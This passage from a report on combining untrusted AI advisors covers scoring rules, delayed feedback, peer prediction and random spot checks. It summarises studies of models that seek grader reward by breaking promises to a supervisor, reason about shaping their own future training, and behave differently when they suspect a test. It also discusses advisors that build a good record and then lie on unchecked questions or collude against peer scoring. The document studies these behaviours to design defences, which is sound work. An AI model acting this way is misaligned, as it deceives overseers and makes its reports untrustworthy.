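for every action and state. No single advisor has to share the user's goals, and the user doesn't have to know the weights. If one advisor values installing the update 0.3 more than the company does and another values it 0.1 less, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel the biases exactly. If both value it 0.3 more, no weights can cancel them, and the smallest possible ε is 0.15.

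In the model, AI providers first commit to how their systems will converse, and the user then makes the best use of them. Suppose that any provider could switch to the behavior of a perfectly aligned system, and that the user would get the same result whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the result is no better when measured by the weighted mixture of their goals. That mixture is within ε of the user's own goals, so the user already does within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned advisor would achieve.

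Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this. The first applies if an aligned advisor could lead the user to the best action. The second needs only approximate learning, but requires the user to report beliefs honestly and choose with some randomness. Its general bound is far from practical, because with two possible actions, getting one of its error terms down to 0.1 with a 5% chance of failure would take about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. The third is the most useful for a company and needs neither assumption. The user tests all the advisors, then signs up only the best one, and the 2ε guarantee holds in every equilibrium.

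The evidence is mostly about whether the condition is realistic. One experiment used a model's judgments of 1,000 ethical scenarios as the user's values, and 100 reworded versions of its prompt as stand-ins for imperfect advisors. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor. For average human film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the restrictions on the weights. A plain average did badly, and on the films it was worse than the best single advisor. In opinion surveys, mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people better than any one model did.

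These tests measure average error, but the theorem requires the mixture to be close for every action and state. The researchers also fitted the weights to values they already knew, and none of these advisors was trying to influence anyone. A separate simulation included up to six strategic advisors and up to nine actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second advisor improved the result significantly.

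The main question is whether the biases of real AI systems cancel. Collina and colleagues show that they probably will if each system's goals equal the user's plus independent random errors that average zero. With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula gives 254 as the number of systems needed. Language models make correlated mistakes on tests, which suggests that the errors in their goals may not be independent either. If every system on the market slightly prefers the option that gives AI more autonomy, adding more of them will not cancel that bias.

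The guarantee also relies on commitment, meaning the system the company tested must be the one that later gives the advice. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a deployed model's weights are fixed. But a model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is grading it.

### What AI models seem to want

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test for this. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, meaning whatever process scores its output. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers told the two apart by changing the model's beliefs.

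Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The models were snapshots from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often they broke the promise.

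| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while the influence of other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

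A model that wants reward for its own sake is close to the advisor that the theorems about wagering mechanisms assume. It doesn't care whether the company installs the update, and a $10 million question matters no more to it than any other with the same score at stake. It should report honestly if it believes that a proper scoring rule will grade it, and the 9% figure suggests how much that belief can matter. The danger is in questions that nobody will grade, and in chances to tamper with the grading or the outcome. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research suggests satisfying models' unintended wishes when this takes few resources, and stopping if the models act dangerously.

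But a model may also seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Such a model would also give honest forecasts on ordinary questions, but it would stop when it cared more about a decision than about its standing. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these two motives, and the models in these experiments weren't making forecasts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks. The classic reward-seeker is a myopic advisor because it wants a high reward in the current episode, but models with these similar motives needn't be myopic.

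There is some evidence of models looking further ahead. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its present actions might shape later training. It did so unprompted, in test scenarios that didn't mention training. In the published examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training.

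These transcript examples show that GLM-5.3 has one of the abilities needed to build up a good record and then exploit it, but they don't show that it would do so. An advisor that reasons this way could answer low-stakes questions well to improve its record, then use the stakes to decide when to exploit it.

The company can make it harder for an advisor to tell which questions are critical. Suppose that nine out of ten questions that look critical are decoys whose answers the company already knows, and that it expels any advisor that clearly lies on one. An advisor that lies the first time it sees a question that looks critical then has only a 10% chance of influencing a real decision. The decoys have to be convincing, because a model may behave well when it suspects a test. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 directly that its grader and its users wanted different coding styles, the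 model treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the users wanted.

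## What to do when answers come late or never

A company can build an advisor's track record only from questions that get answered. It knows within days whether an update caused an outage, but it has to wait to learn whether a supplier will still be in business in five years. If it considers two updates and installs one, it never learns how the other would have done. If it asks whether last year's outage drove customers away, it will never get an answer, because nobody can observe the same year without the outage.

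If the company might not take the option it asks about, it can choose partly at random, as in the decision markets described earlier. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes another problem with such questions. A market might forecast more deaths with a health program than without it, even if the program works, because a government would adopt the program only if deaths were already high.

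### What delay does to weights

Suppose the company asks one question a week and each answer takes a year to arrive. An advisor can then give about 52 dishonest reports before it loses any weight. The delay also weakens its incentive to be honest. WSU is truthful for advisors that care about their weight on the next question, but a report can't affect that weight if its outcome is a year away, so the advisor has to care about its influence next year for the incentive to work.

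Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on a simple remedy by Weinberger and Ordentlich, which is to keep several separate sets of weights and use them in turn. If each answer arrives τ questions late, τ + 1 sets are enough for every set to see its last outcome before its next turn. If a method's regret over T questions is at most f(T) without delay, it is now at most

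(τ + 1) × f(T/(τ + 1)).

Using τ + 1 separate sets multiplies WSU's bound by √(τ + 1). With 10 advisors, 1,000 questions and a delay of 52 questions, the bound rises from 96 to about 699, or 0.70 per question. Because the sets share no information, the company has to detect the same dishonest advisor separately in each of the 53 sets.

Delay increases regret that much when losses can change at any time. Joulani and colleagues show that if losses vary at random around fixed averages, delay only adds an amount of regret roughly proportional to the number of answers outstanding at once. This result may apply to an incompetent advisor, but it does not apply to a saboteur that chooses when to lie.

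The company can instead keep one set of weights and learn more slowly. *AAA* (2020), a paper on combining programs that track objects in video, gives a bound of order √((T + D) ln K) for this approach, where D is the total delay. If no answer arrives until the end, D is about T²/2 and the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer guarantees any learning. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) gives a related guarantee that likewise holds as long as the total delay grows more slowly than T².

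Delay does more harm when many open questions depend on the same event. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) illustrates this with coin tosses. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they see each coin only after making all their predictions about it. The right forecast is always 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 each time. A gambler that always reports 1 (certain heads) has a higher expected loss. But at least nine tenths of all the predictions so far concern the latest coin, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average loss drops to 0.1 or less, below that of a forecaster that always reports 0.5. If the panel includes this gambler and another that always reports 0 (certain tails), no method can make its average regret tend to zero.

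A company would have this problem if it asked a hundred five-year questions that all depended on whether one supplier survived. Garrabrant and colleagues address this by comparing two advisors only on a series of questions, each asked after the company learned the previous answer. Their algorithm eventually matches any advisor that always gives the true probabilities, but the guarantees on how long this takes are very weak, and they don't consider the algorithm practical. With five-year questions, the series would grow by only one question every five years.

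### Why a good record may not carry over

If the company uses the weights its advisors earned on quick questions for slow ones, it may favor the worse advisor. Suppose A's loss is 0.05 lower than B's on weekly outages but 0.05 higher on five-year forecasts. If they start with equal weights and only the outage questions get answers, WSU with η = 0.1 gives A 73% of the weight after 200 questions, and A keeps that weight on the five-year forecasts.

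Research on training models faces a similar difficulty. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for getting true answers to hard questions from a model when correct answers are available only for easy questions or not at all. All the methods did worse when the data contained some conspicuous feature other than truth, and many were overconfident on normative questions. Combining several variants of a method helped with some of the misleading features but didn't solve the problem. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers, so such failures could go unnoticed.

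*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no correct answers. It did no better than random guessing when the researchers preferred poems that mentioned the sun but didn't tell the model about this preference. Similarly, a company with unusual standards for suppliers can't expect its advisors to discover them by agreeing with one another.

These experiments test whether a method generalizes, not whether a ranking of advisors does. An untrusted advisor could also, as discussed earlier, recognize the questions that nobody will check and lie only on those.

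### Scoring advisors against one another

If there is no outcome to score against, the company can compare each report with the other reports, a method called peer prediction. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) uses the example of a plumber. A good plumber does good work 90% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time, and customers start out 80% sure that this plumber is good. A website pays a customer $1.54 for reporting "good" or $2.62 for reporting "bad", but only if another customer's report matches.

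A customer who sees good work becomes more confident in the plumber and thinks there is an 87% chance that the other customer saw good work too. After bad work, that chance is 39%. If the other customer is honest, the expected payments are:

| | Report "good" | Report "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw good work | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Saw bad work | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Honesty is better by $1 in both cases, so it is an equilibrium. But always reporting "bad" is also an equilibrium. If everyone does it, every report matches and everyone gets $2.62, nearly twice the average of about $1.41 for honest customers.

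Jurca and Faltings's solution needs at least four reporters. It pays for a report when all but one of the others agree with it, and pays almost nothing when everyone agrees. This works because even a good plumber sometimes does bad work, so honest reports from a large group should rarely be unanimous. With four customers, their formula pays about $12.40 for a "bad" report that meets this condition and $6.30 for a "good" one. An honest customer expects to earn about $1.83, and customers who all say "bad" get nothing. The expected payment for honesty is still at least $1 higher than for lying. If a reporter could gain $1,000 from a lie, the website would have to multiply all the payments by more than 1,000.

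Other schemes in the paper handle groups that assign different lies to different members. If more than half of the reporters collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, protecting against collusion cost almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of the reporters colluded, but the cost rose exponentially above that share.

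Fake identities are harder to handle because their owner cares only about the total payment. Jurca and Faltings prove that one honest outside report is enough to make honesty the owner's best strategy, even if the owner controls all the other reports. But the cost again rises exponentially once the owner controls more than half of the reports. All these payments also require the operator and the reporters to agree on the probabilities, such as the 90% and 15% for plumbers. A company might know them if several AI agents tested the same update on separate machines, but probably not for a one-off question about a supplier.

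Students who grade one another's essays could all base their grades on length, which takes no effort to see and gives them something to agree on. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that no mechanism can always make honest grading the most rewarding equilibrium if it uses only the graders' reports and doesn't know how their information is related. Language models trained on much the same text share many such shortcuts.

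Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving market avoids one of these problems. Advisors report in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and after every report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few advisors get a flat fee. Everyone else earns more the closer they moved the forecast to the final one. If A moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 and the market closes at 0.9, A earns

0.9 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.33.

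Nobody earns anything if nobody moves the forecast, so advisors can't profit by all repeating the same number. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the advisors start from the same prior, their evidence is independent given the true answer, and enough of them report after a given advisor to outweigh that advisor's effect on the final forecast. The last advisor receives a flat fee, which gives it no reason either to lie or to be honest, even though its report sets almost everyone else's pay.

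*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, is skeptical of markets that settle at their own final price. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organizers paid out on the final prices only because the replications took too long. The traders had expected the replication results to settle their bets, so the market's success is weak evidence of how people trade when they know that no outcome will.

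### Language models that predict one another's answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers from language models. To score one model's answer, they use a second model's answer to the same question and a third model, the "expert", which can be much weaker than the other two. The expert estimates how likely the second model was to write what it wrote, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after reading it. The first model's score is

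log Pr(second answer, given the first) − log Pr(second answer).

If the first answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, its author scores ln 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of models and every expert. It assumes that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess others' mistakes, while someone who hasn't can't predict the right solution. Models that all give the same stock answer score about zero, because the expert can predict that answer without help.

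Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. Another equilibrium may have the same expected score. For example, if every model swapped "safe" and "unsafe" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well.

A second theorem does not assume a shared prior but needs large, diverse groups of models and experts. Suppose that there are four possible answers, that seeing one model's answer changes the probability of another's by a factor of at most 2.7, and that the models' own estimates differ by no more than that factor. To be 95% sure that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the formula requires about 1,470 models and the same number of experts. The true requirement may be higher, because the theorem's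 formula divides by 0.1 while its proof divides by 0.1 squared.

The experiments used far smaller groups. In the training experiment, four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on a language-model judge's ratings recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

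In other tests, Qiu and colleagues checked how well the scores distinguished honest from deceptive copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally improved as the gap widened. They argue that a strong expert can work out the answer alone, while a weak one relies on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's predictions more and gets a lower score. They found the same trend with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

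The method is much less impressive when the expert is strong. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the correctness of answers for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
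| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A company should use a trusted judge if it has one about as capable as its advisors. Peer prediction is for advisors stronger than anything the company trusts. Even then, the company needs some questions with known answers to find an expert that works. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter participants, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on only 44%.

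The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Many questions without checkable answers are closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

Most importantly, the method can reward liars when there are enough of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher against two liars, but results were mixed against three. The liars in these tests followed a prompt and weren't trying to game the scoring, and neither theorem covers collusion.

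### Using peers to reduce luck

*WOMAC*, a scoring method for contests that do have outcomes, instead uses peer reports to try to reduce the effect of luck. Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. A forecaster that reported 0.06 has a squared loss of 0.88, even though its forecast was off by only 0.01. If the best combination of the other forecasts was 0.04, WOMAC scores the forecaster against that number rather than the outcome, and the loss is 0.0004.

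To find the best combination of forecasts, WOMAC leaves out the forecaster it is scoring and uses the outcomes to learn which of the others to rely on. In practice, it averages the forecasts of the most accurate few percent. In an idealized contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities, honest forecasting is an equilibrium under certain assumptions about what forecasters know. A less noisy estimate of those probabilities makes the best forecaster more likely to win. But there is no proof that WOMAC itself makes honesty optimal.

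The researchers tested WOMAC on two sets of yes-or-no forecasts made by people, one from the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest (50 questions, 1,683 forecasters) and one from a US government program (58 questions, 304 forecasters). They scored everyone on random samples of 5 to 40 questions, then compared those scores with each forecaster's squared error on 10 other questions. On both datasets, WOMAC scores predicted that error substantially better than ordinary scores from the same number of questions. Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters worked best, and results changed little when the researchers used only 100 of the 1,683 forecasters. A panel of three advisors is too small to select a top 5%, so it would benefit much less.

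The general version of the algorithm never uses a question's own outcome to score forecasts on that question. A company could therefore use resolved questions to learn which advisors to rely on, then score five-year forecasts today against those advisors' forecasts. Nobody seems to have tried this. It would work only if skill and honesty carried over to long-term questions, and it would penalize an advisor that knew more than its peers. If the true probability is 0.9 and the best peers all say 0.5, an honest report of 0.9 has a loss of 0.16, while a copied 0.5 has none.

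### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | What the company needs | Honest advisors it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a random sample | Money and evaluators it trusts | None |
| Short-term proxies | Quick questions on which advisors behave as they do on slow ones | None |
| Jurca and Faltings's payments | Known probabilities for what reporters will see | About two thirds at reasonable cost |
| Qiu and colleagues' scores | A weak, honest expert | More than half, to be safe |
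| Self-resolving market | A shared prior and independent evidence | All the others, including the last |
| WOMAC on open questions | Outcomes on similar questions | The advisors with the best records |

Checking a random sample is the safest of these, because it works even if every advisor is dishonest. If a thorough investigation costs $2,000, checking a tenth of 1,000 questions costs $200,000 instead of $2 million. WSU stays truthful if the company draws the sample after the reports are in and updates the weights only on those questions. But the weights adjust ten times more slowly. At η = 0.1, an advisor whose loss is 0.1 above average would lose half its weight after about 690 questions instead of 69.

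Gao and colleagues compared two ways of using such checks. One pays for agreement with a trusted evaluator on the checked answers and a flat amount for the rest. The other uses peer prediction for the rest. They proved that peer prediction needs more checks for every suitable mechanism they knew of, though they had expected it to need fewer. The flat payment also worked in practice, over three years of peer grading in a large class. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures a peer-prediction mechanism by the share of answers a company would have to check to do as well. A mechanism with a value of 0.2 is worth using only if it costs less than checking one answer in five.

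The company can't pay to make a five-year question resolve sooner, so it has to rely on proxies. It can ask a related question that resolves earlier, such as whether the supplier will miss a payment this quarter. It can also check whether an advisor's forecasts are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures this by how much a trader could earn from the contradictions. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can sell a contract on each for 0.60 and keep at least 0.20. These scores are available immediately, and they correlated with the models' later Brier scores. They are useful for finding incompetent advisors, but a liar can pass by answering every related question as if its false claim were true.

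The company may also want to focus its checks on questions where the advisors disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. But if it never checks unanimous answers, advisors that agree on a lie will never lose weight for it. Some checks should therefore stay random, regardless of what the advisors report.
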